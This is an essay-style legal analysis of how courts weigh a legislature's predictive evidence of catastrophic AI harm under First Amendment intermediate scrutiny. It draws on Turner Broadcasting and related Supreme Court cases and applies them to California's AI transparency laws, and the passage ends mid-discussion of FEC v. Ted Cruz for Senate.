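# Evidence of predicted catastrophic AI harm under First Amendment intermediate scrutiny

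## What must the government prove when a safety law burdens speech?

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, but courts have never read it as a ban on every law that touches speech. They review such laws under tests of differing strictness, called levels of scrutiny. Under the stricter tests, the government has to justify the law with reasons and usually evidence. The middle test, intermediate scrutiny, has governed cases about draft cards, concert noise and cable television. It is hard to apply to some artificial intelligence laws because they aim to prevent catastrophes that have not happened. A legislature that passes such a law relies on a predictive judgment, which is a conclusion about what will probably happen, reached before complete evidence exists. The legal dispute is over how much of that judgment a court should accept and what proof it should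 require.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful AI models that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. They apply to frontier developers, companies that train AI models using more computation than a statutory threshold. California's SB 53, for instance, requires these developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm above a stated threshold of deaths, injuries or damage.

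Suppose a developer sues California to escape that duty. Its lawyers argue that the state is forcing the company to speak, that no AI model has ever caused a catastrophe of the kind the statute describes, and that publishing a document on a website would not prevent one. The state's lawyers reply that a law meant to prevent catastrophes is useless if the state has to wait for the first one. Elon Musk's company xAI has already brought a similar suit against California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine the safety-framework laws.

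In most challenges to a statute, the challenger carries the burden of proof and loses if the court can think of any rational basis for the law. But when an AI developer challenges a safety law on speech grounds, it only has to show that the law burdens speech, and the state then has to justify the law. So if neither side can prove how likely an AI catastrophe is, the state loses unless the court accepts the legislature's forecast in place of some of the missing proof. The Supreme Court's two Turner Broadcasting decisions of the 1990s are the main authority for doing so.

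### The tests

Courts apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test, to most content-based laws, which are those that single out speech for what it says or that rest on disagreement with its message. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the government must then show that it has narrowly tailored the law to serve compelling interests, and few laws survive. Under strict scrutiny, narrow tailoring requires the law to be the least speech-restrictive means of reaching its goal.

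Intermediate scrutiny began with *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a protester's conviction for burning his draft registration card. David Paul O'Brien burned the card on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse on March 31, 1966. Prosecutors charged him under a 1965 amendment that made it a crime to knowingly destroy such a card, and he argued that the burning was symbolic speech. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for the Court, doubted that people can turn any conduct into speech just by intending to express an idea, but he assumed for argument's sake that O'Brien's conduct was partly expressive. He wrote that when one act combines speech with something other than speech, a strong enough government interest in regulating the other part can justify an incidental limit on the speech.

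In United States v. O'Brien (1968), Chief Justice Warren set four conditions for upholding a law that incidentally restricts speech. The law must be within the government's constitutional power, and it must further an important or substantial interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the restriction on speech must be no greater than is essential to further it.

The government had to prove little to meet these conditions. The Court reasoned that destroying a card defeated its purposes, which were to show that a man had registered, help him and his local board communicate, and remind him to report changes of address or status. The Court did not ask how many burned cards had delayed the draft.

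The Court has rejected a literal reading of "no greater than is essential," which sounds almost as demanding as strict scrutiny. The case began with years of complaints to New York City about the volume of concerts that Rock Against Racism sponsored at a bandshell in Central Park. In 1986 the city required every performer there to use the city's sound equipment and technician. A federal appeals court struck the rule down because the city had not proved that the rule was the least intrusive way to control the volume. The court reasoned that the city could have, for example, installed a volume limiter or, as a last resort, cut the power.

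In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a lower court and held that a content-neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speech need not be the least restrictive one available. The rule passes if it promotes a substantial government interest that would be achieved less effectively without it, and if it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court also said that this standard differs little, if at all, from the *O'Brien* test, and that judges should defer to New York City's reasonable view of how to control concert noise.

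In *Ward*, the Court also treated content neutrality as mainly a question of the government's purpose. It tightened that test in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), holding that a law that draws lines by subject matter on its face is content-based even if the government's motive is innocent.

One passage in *Ward* would help California against the hypothetical developer. The city had also worried about performers whose amplification was too weak for the audience to hear. Rock Against Racism's concerts were more than loud enough, but the U.S. Supreme Court considered this irrelevant because a rule's validity depends on its relation to the overall problem, not on how much good it does in an individual case. By the same reasoning, a developer with an excellent safety record could not defeat a framework law merely by proving that its own models are harmless. But New York City had much stronger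 evidence of noise than any state has of AI catastrophe. The trial court had heard five days of testimony, and the city could cite past concerts and complaints instead of having to predict that the bandshell would be noisy.

Commercial speech, such as advertising, has its own test. In December 1973 New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted electricity use because it had found that the state lacked the fuel to meet demand that winter, according to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw. Three years later the shortage had eased, but the regulator proposed to keep the ban. The utility Central Hudson objected, and in 1980 the Supreme Court sided with it. Annenberg Classroom's *Court Establishes Commercial Speech Test* lists the four steps from the case. The speech must not be misleading or involve illegal activity. If it passes that step, the government's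 interest must be significant, and the regulation must directly advance that interest and go no further than the interest requires.

The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that less advertising would reduce demand, but the regulator lost at the last step because its total ban also blocked advertising for uses of electricity that would waste none. The regulator also argued that advertising would make electricity rates less fair. The Court rejected that justification because it considered the effect too speculative, and an AI developer's lawyers would cite that part of the opinion.

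### Three separate things to prove

The tests in *O'Brien*, *Ward* and *Central Hudson* are worded differently, but each requires the state to show that its interest is important, that the harm it fears is real, and that the law will reduce that harm without excessively burdening speech.

The government can easily show that preventing mass death is a substantial interest, since courts have found substantial interests in keeping a park quiet and in maintaining draft paperwork. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein 2024) calls the interest in avoiding AI catastrophes "undoubtedly" substantial and notes that the Supreme Court has said the same of preventing petty crime. Opponents of AI regulation do not seem to disagree. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom that attacks most current proposals to regulate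 chatbots, accepts that preventing suicide is a compelling interest, which is the higher standard that strict scrutiny requires. If preventing individual deaths meets that standard, it would be hard to deny that preventing thousands of deaths does too.

The developer will therefore concede that point and contest the other two, which require different evidence. A survey in which AI researchers put a high probability on catastrophe bears on whether the harm is real, but not on whether publishing a safety framework would help. A study showing that companies behave more carefully once they have to disclose their practices could persuade a judge that disclosure works, but it would leave open whether there is any catastrophe to avert. California would need both kinds of evidence. The first involves forecasting what developers and their models will do without the law, and the second involves forecasting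 what difference the law will make.

The last element also limits how much speech the law may burden, and the state may be in a stronger position on that point. In *Ward* the Court described the essence of narrow tailoring as targeting the source of an evil without significantly restricting speech that does not cause it. A statute that covers only a few companies above a computing threshold is easier to defend on that ground than one that covers every chatbot. The developer would reply that a law that does nothing to prevent catastrophe burdens too much speech, however few companies it covers.

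A state can make its case easier to prove by how it describes its interest. Transformer reports that in the AB 2013 case, California relies on consumers' need for accurate information when deciding what to buy. If it defended a safety-framework law in the same way, it would have to prove that customers and the public lack information about how developers handle risk, which is much easier than proving that a catastrophe is coming. The developer would argue that information about an imaginary danger is worthless. The two sides would therefore probably still dispute how real the danger is, though the answer would matter less.

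### Whether the law regulates speech at all

All of this assumes that intermediate scrutiny applies, and it may not. The law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that many safety duties raise no First Amendment issue. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against their misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. They argue that a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them and no human can read them. They say the output isn't human expression either, because developers build these systems to be able to produce nearly anything, including statements that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse. They therefore treat AI models as tools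 for expression, which get some constitutional protection but less than speech itself. They compare a rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies. If a court did find some expression in weights or output, they argue that it should apply intermediate scrutiny, which they think the bill would have passed.

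In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail without first having to ask for it. Barthold sees no reason why a reader should have a weaker right to a language model's output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court recognized a social media platform's curation of its feed as protected editorial activity, and Barthold puts an AI company's choice of training data, objectives and guardrails in the same class. On this view, most current proposals are content-based and fail strict scrutiny. The courts have not settled the matter. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal district judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech at that stage, and the parties later settled.

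The two positions conflict less often than their titles suggest. Barthold examines bills on subjects such as companion chatbots for minors and AI-generated professional advice, and accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity. A duty to protect model weights from theft would therefore probably survive under either position. The two disagree about a duty to stop a model from giving out instructions for a biological weapon, since Barthold regards a "duty of care" over output as a duty to censor.

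The duty to publish a safety framework fits neither argument neatly. People at the company write the framework, so it does not matter whether weights or outputs are speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold assume that a state regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish information about its products. A law that dictates what a speaker must say normally faces strict scrutiny. If the disclosure counts as commercial speech, a court may instead apply *Central Hudson* or the still more lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising. *Zauderer* permits compelled statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" if they reasonably relate to a substantial government interest and are not unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has already refused to treat the risk reports required by one children's online safety law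 as commercial speech, because the law required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. A safety framework is also full of opinions about risk, so a developer would argue that the same reasoning applies.

The AB 2013 case shows that the level of scrutiny is still an open question. xAI wants strict scrutiny, and California wants something close to rational-basis review. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny under Central Hudson. xAI presented its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on November 18, 2026, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

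The rest of this discussion assumes intermediate scrutiny unless otherwise noted, because evidence of predicted harm is most likely to decide a case at that level. Most laws fail strict scrutiny regardless of the evidence of danger, and a state has to prove relatively little under the lenient tests.

How much evidence a judge sees also depends on the form of the suit. A facial challenge claims that a law is unconstitutional in all or most of its applications. An as-applied challenge attacks only its use against a particular party, as when O'Brien argued that the government could not punish him for burning his draft card. A challenger who wants a preliminary injunction, which suspends enforcement while the case goes on, must persuade the judge before trial that it is likely to win. xAI asked for one against AB 2013, and Bernal refused, finding it too early to tell whether the law demands more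 disclosure than necessary. At that stage nobody has cross-examined an expert, and much of the evidence may come from the legislative record, which consists of the findings, hearings, reports and studies that lawmakers had before them when they passed the law.

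## How far do courts defer to a legislature's predictions?

The leading cases on how much a legislative record has to prove are about cable television. By 1992 about 60 percent of American households subscribed to cable, and almost every community had only one cable system. Local broadcast stations still reached the other 40 percent over the air, but they needed a place on the local cable system to reach its subscribers. The system's owner competed with them for viewers and advertising.

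After three years of hearings on the cable industry, Congress overrode a presidential veto on October 5, 1992, to pass the Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act. The Act's "must-carry" provisions required most cable systems to set aside up to a third of their channels for local commercial stations that asked to be carried, and to carry local public stations too. Congress predicted in the statute that without these rules, cable operators would drop more local stations, refuse to carry others, or move stations to worse channel positions. The stations would then lose advertising revenue, which would endanger free local television.

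Cable operators and companies that make cable programs challenged the rules, which reduced the operators' control over what they showed and left the program makers fewer channels to compete for. A three-judge federal district court upheld the rules in 1993 without a trial, and the challengers appealed directly to the Supreme Court.

### The 1994 decision

In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), known as *Turner I*, five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that rules requiring cable systems to carry local broadcast stations were content-neutral, because they favored stations for broadcasting over the air, regardless of what the stations showed. Intermediate scrutiny therefore applied. The five readily agreed that Congress's goals were important but split over whether the government had proved enough.

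Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote this part of the opinion for a plurality of four justices. He said that a government defending a limit on speech must do more than "posit the existence of the disease sought to be cured." It must show that the harm is real, not merely conjectural, and that the law will relieve the harm in a direct and material way. He took the requirement that the harm be real from *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993).

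Kennedy divided Congress's forecast into two claims. The first was that without the rules, cable operators would refuse to carry significant numbers of stations, and the second was that those stations would then deteriorate badly or fail. Congress had some evidence of how operators behaved without must-carry rules, because a federal appeals court had struck down earlier versions in 1985 and 1987. In a 1988 survey by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and cable, about 20 percent of cable systems reported having dropped or refused at least one local station. But the survey did not establish when this had happened or how many stations were soon carried again. There was even less evidence for the second claim. Nobody had shown that a station had gone bankrupt, given up its license, cut back its broadcasts or lost serious revenue because of a cable operator's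 decision. The plurality also wanted findings on how much cable programming the rules would displace.

In the same opinion, Kennedy set out the rule of deference that a state defending an AI safety law would want to use. Courts must defer substantially to Congress's predictive judgments, because lawmakers often have to forecast events without complete evidence. Judges may not weigh all the evidence afresh or replace Congress's predictions with their own. They must still use independent judgment, but only to make sure that Congress "has drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence."

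Justice John Paul Stevens thought the government had already met that standard. He voted to send the case back anyway, because otherwise no outcome would have had five votes. Justice Harry Blackmun, who joined the plurality, noted that the government had given the district court only parts of the record Congress had compiled. Some of the missing proof may already have existed. A state that holds good hearings on AI risk could have the same problem if it gives the judge only a few excerpts.

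### The evidence the Court accepted in 1997

The parties spent another 18 months gathering evidence and produced a record of tens of thousands of pages. The district court again ruled for the government without a trial, by two votes to one. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that ruling 5 to 4 in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997), or *Turner II*.

Kennedy wrote again, and he began with the cable operators' power. Only one percent of communities had more than one cable system, so a station dropped by its local system usually had no other system to turn to. Ownership was also becoming more concentrated. The ten largest operators' share of cable subscribers rose from slightly less than 42 percent in 1985 to nearly 54 percent in 1989.

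Operators had reasons to use this power against broadcasters. Many operators owned stakes in cable channels and could profit by giving those channels the broadcasters' space. Operators also competed with broadcasters for local advertising, which mattered more to them as subscriber growth slowed. A trade newspaper quoted one cable executive as saying that "our job is to promote cable television, not broadcast television." The government's side added declarations from economists. One economist, Roger Noll, concluded that except for a handful of very popular stations, an operator's choice between a broadcaster and a cable channel had little or no effect on subscriptions. If so, operators would lose little money by dropping most stations.

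The U.S. Supreme Court then looked at what cable operators had actually done. In the 1988 FCC survey, 280 of the 912 stations that responded said that cable systems had dropped them or refused to carry them. Even if no other stations were affected, those 280 made up 21 percent of all stations in the country. An expert for the law's defenders later counted 1,261 stations that operators had dropped for at least a year by the time the Act passed. Figures from the challengers' own expert indicated that the typical cable system left out between 19 and 31 percent of local stations in 1992, compared with about 11 percent in 1989.

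These numbers may have understated the danger because the industry knew that Congress was watching. FCC Commissioner James Quello told Congress in 1988 that the abuses so far were just the "tip of the iceberg" and that operators would behave worse once political attention moved elsewhere. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited internal documents that support this. Viacom's chief executive had forbidden anyone to drop or move a broadcast station without his approval, so that the company would not become an example that justified new regulation. Another operator, Storer Communications, told its managers not to "rock the boat" until its legal position was clearer. California could make a similar argument if an AI developer pointed to its clean record, since a company may be more careful while legislators are deciding whether to regulate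 it. But the government in *Turner* could prove the motive from the companies' own memos, and California would need comparable evidence.

To show that dropped stations would suffer, the government relied on statements from dozens of broadcasters about bankruptcies, reduced operations and lost revenue. Stations without cable carriage also had trouble borrowing money. A study that a large cable operator prepared in 1993 estimated that a popular station in a major market would lose $1.48 million in gross revenue if it lost 5 percent of its cable viewers. Because a cable operator produced this estimate, the cable industry could not easily dismiss it as biased toward broadcasters.

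In *Turner Broadcasting System Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, much of the testimony before Congress had come from broadcasters' trade associations and others who were now defending the law in court. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1997), in a dissent that three other justices joined, wanted judges to treat such witnesses with some skepticism. The majority replied that legislatures normally hear from the people whom a law will affect. Cable companies had sent witnesses too, including Ted Turner, and much of the broadcasters' testimony cited independent sources that others could verify. On this reasoning, a court should not disregard testimony about AI risk just because the witness campaigns for regulation or works for a competitor, though supporting data would help.

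The government also supplied the missing evidence of the law's burden. Cable operators had met their obligations 87 percent of the time by using empty channels. Of the country's 11,628 cable systems, 94.5 percent had not dropped any programming, and the rest had dropped an average of 1.22 services each. Broadcasters gained 5,880 of about 500,000 cable channels. The challengers mostly accepted these figures but argued that national averages hid crowding on urban systems, and that each of the 5,880 channels was still an infringement of someone's speech. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the burden modest. The challengers had conceded that operators would drop most of the added stations if the law allowed it, so the Court treated 5,880 as a rough measure of the law's benefit as well as its burden.

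### What "substantial evidence" requires

Courts had long used the phrase "substantial evidence" when reviewing administrative agencies' decisions. On remand, Judge Stanley Sporkin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took his definition from a 1938 case about the National Labor Relations Board. Under that definition, evidence is substantial if "a reasonable mind might accept" it as adequate to support the conclusion.

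The U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress gets more deference than an agency does, for two reasons. First, Congress can gather and evaluate large amounts of data better than a court can, though this resembles the usual argument for trusting an agency's expertise. Second, the Constitution gives Congress the legislative power, and judges who demanded too much proof would take over part of its authority to make national policy. For the same reason, Congress does not have to compile the kind of formal record that an agency or a trial court does. The Court did not say how much less evidence Congress needs, and since it spoke only of Congress, it left open whether state legislatures get the same deference. It said deference has special significance when lawmakers regulate industries undergoing rapid economic and technological change, which describes AI at least as well as it described the cable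 industry.

Under this standard, the government can win even if the legislature's prediction might be wrong. The cable companies had good evidence that broadcasting was healthy. During the years without must-carry rules, only 31 stations had gone off the air, while 263 new ones had started. The average cable system voluntarily carried stations that accounted for about 97 percent of viewing in homes without cable. The Court agreed that the growth in broadcasting could reasonably suggest Congress was mistaken. But the growth rate had fallen from 4.5 percent in 1986 to 1.7 percent by 1992, and broadcasters' advertising revenue had dropped by 11 percent in real terms between 1986 and 1991, while cable's nearly doubled. A recession might have caused some of this decline, but the Court left Congress to decide which explanation was better.

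In most lawsuits, when qualified experts disagree about an important fact, the judge has to hold a trial. Sporkin thought that in *Turner* the "battle of experts" helped the government, because it suggested that Congress had substantial evidence on its side. That slightly overstates the point, since an expert can disagree without having any evidence. But under *Turner II*, a developer could not defeat an AI safety law merely by producing eminent researchers who consider catastrophe unlikely. It would have to show that the legislature could not reasonably have believed the researchers who disagree with them.

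The Court was less clear about evidence that appeared after Congress voted. It said the question was whether the record before Congress supported the prediction, yet it relied on expert declarations and industry memos that Congress had never seen. The 1994 plurality had invited the parties to add such material, and the 1997 majority treated it as confirmation that Congress had been reasonable. Some of it, such as the count of channels that broadcasters gained under the law, could not have existed when Congress voted. A state could therefore try to defend an AI law with research on models released after its legislature voted. But Congress had compiled more than 18,000 pages of evidence before it passed the Cable Act, so *Turner II* is weak authority for using later research to defend a law whose legislature had almost no evidence when it voted.

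The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter about letting the parties change the law's purpose. Judge Stephen Williams, who dissented in the district court, observed that both sides were redefining Congress's goals in forms "more readily proven." The government suggested that losing even a few stations would be critical, while the cable companies said the government had to show that the whole broadcast industry would fail. The Court rejected both versions because neither matched the findings in the statute. Congress had wanted to prevent a significant reduction in the stations available to households without cable, and the Court tested the evidence against that goal. The same approach could cause trouble for a state that passes a law to prevent catastrophe and then defends it in court mainly as a way to inform customers. The state would be safer if it wrote both purposes into the statute.

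### The dissents

Williams accepted that cable operators had a motive to favor their own channels. But he concluded from the growing number of broadcast stations, their advertising revenue and their profits that the broadcast industry as a whole was not in serious danger. He would have struck down the rules because he thought Congress could have achieved its legitimate goals with less restrictive measures.

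O'Connor first argued that the rules should face strict scrutiny because the government was really defending them as a way to preserve high-quality local programs, a content-based reason. She then argued that the rules failed even intermediate scrutiny. She agreed that courts owe deference to Congress's predictions, but she thought the majority had accepted untested assumptions instead of evidence.

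O'Connor's main complaint was that the majority counted dropped stations without considering where they were or whether anyone watched them. Federal Trade Commission staff had found in 1991 that most stations left off cable were either distant network stations that duplicated local ones or local stations with few viewers. The majority replied that the viewership evidence had methodological flaws, and that the stations added under the law had ratings at least as high as those of the cable programs they replaced. O'Connor considered those ratings irrelevant because they measured what cable subscribers watched, while the law was supposed to protect people without cable.

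She also doubted the supposed motive. Advertising brought in one to five percent of most large cable operators' revenue, and an operator that dropped popular stations to get more of it would risk losing subscribers, whose fees made up nearly all the rest. The majority answered that people would probably give up a few stations to get dozens of cable channels, and cited Noll's evidence that most stations had little effect on subscriptions.

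O'Connor also pointed to figures that the U.S. Supreme Court's majority did not discuss. In 499 of 504 local markets, at least as many commercial stations existed in 1992 as in 1987. The bankruptcies in the record came from the same 23 stations, which were apparently new. The majority responded to her general demand for more detail about particular markets by saying that such a requirement would improperly burden Congress.

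Two of O'Connor's objections would be especially useful to an AI developer. The first is that Congress relied on old evidence when it rejected the idea that viewers could simply use a switch to change between cable and an antenna. She complained that nearly all the data on the switches' technical problems were about six years old when the Act passed, and wrote that deference on fast-changing technology should not extend to judgments based on outdated information. The majority did have newer evidence, including a 1991 study which found that few households had the switches and that most households with them had never used them. A legislature that relied on tests of AI models from even two years earlier would be more vulnerable to this objection, because the models change much faster than television equipment did.

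She also objected that the majority's account of the law's benefit was circular. It had treated as the benefit the 5,880 channels that the law forced cable operators to give to broadcasters, when the law's purpose was to stop anticompetitive behavior and keep broadcasting alive. The majority had a partial answer, because a place on cable brings a station viewers and revenue. A state defending a safety-framework law would find the objection harder to answer. It could easily count the frameworks that companies had published, but this would not show that any of them had made a catastrophe less likely.

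Justice Stephen Breyer supplied the fifth vote to uphold the law, but he did not accept the argument that it was needed to prevent unfair competition. He agreed that without the law, cable systems would probably carry significantly fewer stations and the quality of broadcast programming would suffer. But he upheld it because it gave people without cable a wider choice of programs, so there were First Amendment interests on both sides. A state could make a similar argument for a law that gives the public information about AI risks, but the argument would be a stretch for a law that restricts what a model may tell its users.

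### Extrapolating a trend and predicting a first event

The developer's best way to distinguish *Turner* is to argue that Congress was extrapolating from past events, while a legislature worried about AI catastrophe has no earlier catastrophe to extrapolate from. When Congress acted, cable operators had already dropped many stations and some stations had failed, and Congress predicted more of both.

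Several passages in *Turner II* support this distinction. The U.S. Supreme Court said that harmful conduct by cable operators was "more than a theoretical possibility" in 1992, citing evidence that they had already engaged in it. It allowed Congress to forecast that a five-year downward trend would continue. The Court also said that Congress need not wait "until the entire harm occurs." That is its most helpful sentence for a state, but even it seems to imply that part of the harm has occurred. In 1994, the plurality had refused to uphold the law partly because nobody had shown that a single station had been hurt.

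In 1994 a U.S. Supreme Court plurality applied the same test to laws that "prevent anticipated harms" as to laws that redress past ones, and it did not say that a legislature must show that the harm has already happened. It asked for more explanation of the "predictive or historical evidence" behind the Act, which suggests that either kind could count. It also quoted an appeals court's statement that the government needs "either empirical support or at least sound reasoning" for a measure that burdens speech.

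Stevens went further, writing that even without historical evidence of operators dropping stations, Congress could reasonably have inferred that they soon would, because they controlled access to viewers and had a financial motive to use that control. He also thought the unpredictability of the law's effects was a reason to let it proceed and see what happened. A state regulating AI would argue similarly that models can do certain dangerous things, that some people want those things done, and that a legislature does not have to wait until somebody succeeds. However, Stevens was writing only for himself, about an economic regulation with incidental effects on speech. The 1997 majority quoted his remark that an industry need not be "in its death throes" before Congress protects it, but it did not repeat his point about historical evidence, which it did not need because the record showed thousands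 of drops.

The difference between a trend and a first event clearly matters, but it is not decisive under either opinion. It is also less sharp than the developer would claim. The serious decline in free local television that Congress feared had not happened by 1992, and the number of stations was still rising. Congress inferred a large harm from many smaller ones, which was fairly easy because each failed station was itself a small part of the feared decline. An ordinary crime committed with an AI model's help is not a small part of a mass-casualty attack in the same way. The state would have to explain how one could lead to the other, and the court would want evidence for each step.

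*Turner I* suggests that a court might want evidence even for steps in a prediction that look like common sense. Justice Stevens considered it a "practical certainty" that a station would suffer substantial economic harm if the local cable system dropped it, since most households had cable and most of those relied on it entirely. The four justices in the plurality still sent the case back for proof. A state with separate evidence about what models can do, who would misuse them and how often safeguards fail would have a reasonable argument under *Turner*, even with no past catastrophe to cite. A state with only a plausible story connecting those things would be relying on a view that Stevens alone expressed in 1994, unless *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) gave it more support.

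## When is a feared harm real rather than conjectural?

In *Turner I*, Justice Kennedy wrote that the government must prove a harm is real and not merely conjectural. He relied on an opinion he had written a year earlier in a case about an accountant named Scott Fane. Fane had built a practice in New Jersey by phoning small and medium-sized businesses and asking to meet their executives. He could not do this after he moved to Florida, because the state's Board of Accountancy barred accountants from soliciting new clients in person or by phone unless invited.

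In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Board argued that solicitation could lead to fraud and pressure on clients, and make accountants less independent when they audit a client's books. It relied mainly on an affidavit from Louis Dooner, one of its former chairmen. Dooner reasoned that an accountant who solicits clients must need the business and may therefore be willing to bend the rules. Eight justices agreed that the Board's interests were substantial but ruled for Fane because the Board had not shown that its solicitation ban served them.

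The Board had no studies and no anecdotes from Florida or any other state. Twenty-one states placed no specific restrictions on this kind of solicitation, so if it caused fraud, somebody should have been able to find an example. The Board cited a 1981 report from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, but the committee behind it had written that it knew of no empirical data showing that solicitation compromised independence. Kennedy added that the literature on accounting suggested that a business that wants a dishonest audit is more likely to pressure the accountant it already employs than to hire a stranger.

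The Board also argued that it needed a preventive blanket ban because solicitation usually happens in private offices where regulators cannot monitor it. Kennedy accepted that a state may sometimes prohibit conduct that leads to harm instead of punishing the harm afterward. But the state must still show that the problem is serious in fact and that the rule will materially help to solve it. AI safety laws are also preventive, so a developer would quote this passage.

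The comparison with other states would help the developer less. States that let accountants make uninvited calls were a reasonable test of what would happen in Florida without the ban. But a company usually releases an AI model in every state at once, and catastrophes might be rare enough that none would occur for years even if the danger were real. The absence of AI catastrophes in states without safety laws is therefore weak evidence that California doesn't need such a law.

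### Common sense, surveys and complaints

In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co.* (1995), the federal government tried to use common sense to fill gaps in its evidence for a ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels. The ban came from a 1935 statute, which regulators used to reject labels that Coors proposed in 1987. The government argued that without the ban, brewers would compete to sell the strongest beer in what it called a "strength war." The Supreme Court agreed that the government had a substantial interest in preventing a strength war, but it unanimously struck down the ban.

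The government offered more support for its position than Florida's accountancy board had. Brewers already competed on strength in malt liquor, which made up about 3 percent of the malt beverage market. The government also claimed that labels had helped cause a strength war before 1935, and that people are less likely to choose a beer for its strength if the label does not state it. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, did not dispute this last point. But the trial judge had found no credible evidence that labels would promote strength wars, and the lower courts had found that most American drinkers cared more about taste and calories.

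Other parts of federal alcohol policy made the government's fear harder to believe. Brewers could state alcohol content in advertisements in much of the country and signal a strong beer by calling it malt liquor. Winemakers had to print the alcohol content of wines above 14 percent. Thomas concluded that these exceptions would defeat the ban's purpose regardless of the evidence of strength wars. A developer could make a similar argument if an AI law exempted models as dangerous as the ones it covered.

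Thomas also refused to credit the ban for the lack of strength wars since 1935, which he said could have had any number of causes. By the same reasoning, a state could not prove that its AI law was working by pointing to several years without a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe would not prove that the danger was imaginary either, but the uncertainty would hurt the state more because it has the burden of proof.

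Later in 1995, in *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.*, the Court accepted evidence that also had serious weaknesses. The Florida Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, had prohibited them from soliciting accident victims or their relatives by letter for 30 days after an accident. The Bar defended the rule with a 106-page summary of its two-year study of lawyers' advertising. Justice O'Connor, writing for five justices, found the summary sufficient.

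According to the summary, lawyers were mailing 700,000 solicitations a year in Florida, 40 percent of them to accident victims or their survivors. In a survey of Florida adults, 54 percent said that contacting people about accidents violated their privacy. The Bar's consultants also questioned people who had received lawyers' mail in 1987. Of these, 45 percent thought that lawyers designed it to take advantage of "gullible or unstable people," and 27 percent said it had lowered their regard for the legal profession and the courts. The summary also contained critical newspaper editorials and pages of complaints, including one from a person whose mother received a lawyer's letter three days after his father's funeral.

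Kennedy dissented, joined by three other justices. He objected that the Bar, a party to the case, had written the summary itself and left out the actual surveys. He also objected that it gave few details of sample sizes or how respondents were chosen, and did not explain the methods or discuss omitted results. Most of the studies the summary described dealt with television and phone book advertising. By Kennedy's count, at most 34 pages discussed direct mail, and only two of those summarized a study of what Floridians thought about it. He called the material "noteworthy for its incompetence," whereas O'Connor had called the anecdotes noteworthy for their breadth and detail. He noted that when a justice asked what a typical injured person receives in the mail, the Bar's lawyer did not know.

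The Supreme Court majority replied that empirical data did not have to come with "a surfeit of background information." It also stressed that the challengers had never refuted the study and merely asserted that the rule had no factual basis. An AI developer with a large legal budget would hire its own experts to attack the state's studies, and a court might then take methodological flaws more seriously.

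The Bar could also use a survey to measure much of the harm directly, which no state regulating AI catastrophe will be able to do. The harm it wanted to prevent was largely a matter of how people felt, including their distress at receiving the letters and their loss of respect for lawyers. A survey about AI catastrophe can measure how many people expect one, but that is only indirect evidence that one will happen.

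### How much evidence a fear needs

The Supreme Court gave a more general rule in *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), saying that the amount of evidence a government needs "will vary up or down with the novelty and plausibility of the justification raised." Missouri had limited contributions to political candidates, and the challengers complained that it had no empirical evidence of actual corruption or of voters' suspicions. The Court upheld the limits. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) had already explained how large contributions can corrupt politicians and make voters suspicious, so Missouri's fear was neither novel nor implausible, and the state did not need much new proof. In *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* (2003), the Court applied the same rule to large contributions to national political parties.

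The scale also helps explain the earlier cases, though the Court had not yet stated it in this form. Most people would expect a grieving family to resent a lawyer's sales letter, so the Florida Bar could win with a flawed study. It is less obvious that an accountant who phones strangers will falsify an audit, and Florida's accountancy board lost with only Dooner's opinion to support that theory.

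But judges can disagree about which fears are plausible, as they did in *Federal Election Commission v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022). Federal law prohibited campaigns from using more than $250,000 raised after an election to repay a candidate's personal loans. To challenge the law, Senator Cruz lent his 2018 campaign $260,000, leaving $10,000 that it could not repay. The government argued that contributions used to repay these loans were especially likely to corrupt, because the money went to the candidate personally and donors already knew who had won.

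Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, rejected this defense. He quoted *Shrink Missouri*'s statement that the Court has never accepted "mere conjecture" as enough, but he did not mention the sliding scale when he weighed the evidence. Most states had no such limit on repayments, yet the government could not identify any case in which a donor had exchanged money for an official act this way.

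Roberts then went through the government's other evidence:

- News reports suggested that donors who helped to retire a candidate's debt might gain influence or access, but the Court's precedents do not allow the government to restrict contributions for that reason.
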